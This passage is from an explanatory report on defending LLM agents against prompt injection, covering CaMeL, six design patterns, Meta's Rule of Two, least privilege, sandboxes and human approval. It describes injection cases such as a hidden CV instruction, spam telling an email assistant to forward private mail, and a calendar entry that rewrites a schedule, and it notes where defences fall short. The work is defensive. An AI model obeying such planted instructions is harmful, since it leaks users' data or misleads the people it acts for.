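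AgentDojo may also underestimate how much usefulness agents lose to defences in realistic work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on more open-ended tasks, and reports that defences built on GPT-4o lost much more usefulness there than on AgentDojo. Kairos, which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system, did better on these tasks. Without an attack, an agent protected by Kairos completed 51.7% of them, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. Kairos also reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. During attacks, however, the protected agent completed 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

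Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security by itself, because the attacks come from a fixed set. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, without CaMeL. They warn that stronger attacks might still work on it, since every leading model failed at least once in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised. Confidence in CaMeL comes from its design, because once the system has written a plan, no wording can add a step to it.

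### Six patterns for narrower agents

Developers can use the same principle without building all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any harmful action, and describes six ways to do this.

| Pattern | Restriction | Tasks it makes difficult or impossible |
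|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Anything not on the menu, or that depends on an earlier result |
| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text cannot change the list of actions | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, a number or yes/no | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
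| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Following instructions in an email or file |
| Code, then execute | The same, with the plan written as a program, as in CaMeL | The same, and tasks the planner cannot foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on details of the prompt |

The map-reduce pattern would help the recruiter whose software reads a CV with a hidden instruction. A separate model scores each CV, and ordinary software ranks the scores. The hidden instruction can still raise its author's score, but it cannot make the system reject the other candidates. The recruiter can no longer ask a model for a free-form comparison of the candidates.

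In the safest coding-agent design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the main model does not read outside documentation directly. A quarantined model first reduces it to a list of functions in a strict format, which might, for example, limit names to 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive this step, but the step also removes the explanations and examples that programmers find most useful.

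Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs and to combine several patterns.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because a developer can check it without redesigning the agent. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

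Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it:

- If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, it never sees the spam, but it cannot summarise messages from new contacts.
- If it has no access to private data, it has nothing to leak, but it cannot use old messages to answer a question.
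- If it can write only to trusted people, or a person must check each draft, the attacker receives nothing, but the assistant cannot reply to strangers by itself.

The first version still fails if an attacker takes over a trusted friend's account. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents will be hard to fit within the rule, especially those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

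### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible. Requiring a login is not enough to enforce this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is permitted to do there.

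One strict version of least privilege is to choose the tools for each task in advance and disable all the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. The restriction reduced the attack success rate from an already low 4.3% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 86.6% to 25.0%.

Even a few tools can be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. A prompt injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

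A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without affecting the rest of the computer. It can stop an agent from deleting the company's files or contacting unapproved servers, but it may also cut the agent off from software and websites it needs. A sandbox also cannot distinguish proper use of a permitted channel from misuse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injection that makes an agent with permission to send email include confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can catch this because its labels stay attached to the data when the agent puts it in the email.

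### Asking a person to approve

Requiring human approval rules out very little in principle, since a person can allow any action. But it takes up that person's time, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask is much less useful for long or overnight jobs.

People also get used to approving requests. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about once every 250 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

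Careful users can miss attacks too. An email may hide confidential data in characters that do not appear on the screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a coding agent that needs permission to install software. If deceived, it can instead write code that depends on a malicious package, which the programmer may install when the code fails to run.

A design like CaMeL makes user approval more useful by requiring it less often. For example, the interpreter could require approval to send Bob's document only if the address is unfamiliar. But Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that user fatigue remains a problem and that somebody has to write and maintain the rules.

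### Harm within a permitted action

Restrictions on actions do not help if the attacker wants only text. CaMeL would not stop a user from jailbreaking the model to get instructions for making a weapon, because it treats the user's request as trusted and the model can give the instructions without using a tool. Context minimisation can block some attacks by users, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount, but it can do little when the user asks for the dangerous information itself.

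A planted instruction can also corrupt the content of an action the user wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. The boss may then miss a meeting or be asked to approve something the user never proposed. The email could also contain a new injection aimed at the boss's assistant. Meta likewise warns that the Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

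Some requirements apply to a whole task, so a rule that checks one action at a time cannot enforce them. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed to specialists before the agent finishes. Their extension to CaMeL checks the entire plan before it runs and returns any violation to the planner for repair. It can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops to check them.

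### Flaws that programmers removed by design

Parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, freed programmers from having to update a filter after each new attack. The database interprets a command containing a placeholder, and only then inserts the website visitor's text. Programming languages that check every memory access removed another class of flaw, in which too much input overwrites neighbouring data.

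CaMeL fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, as a parameterised query fixes the database command before taking user input. The untrusted text can then only supply values for the plan. Neither protection has to recognise an attack, so both work against new wordings.

However, programmers give up almost nothing by using parameterised queries, because a website never needs a visitor's name to act as a command. But people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", a system that never takes commands from an email cannot do the job. This conflict partly explains the low completion rates on AgentDojo, so developers have much less reason to adopt CaMeL than they had to adopt parameterised queries.

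Unlike a parameterised query, CaMeL also needs rules about who may receive which data from its tools, and people make mistakes when they write them. *The Same Zero* describes a security check that used a list of parameter names, such as "recipient" and "to", to identify where an action was directed. The list omitted "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", the names used in AgentDojo's email tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has enough trouble thinking through security policies himself and worries about asking ordinary users to do it.

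The parallel does not extend to jailbreaks. A parameterised query stops a user's data from changing the programmer's command, but in a jailbreak the user's request is itself the command. No software boundary can separate the two, so the developer still depends on the model or a filter to judge what the user is asking for.
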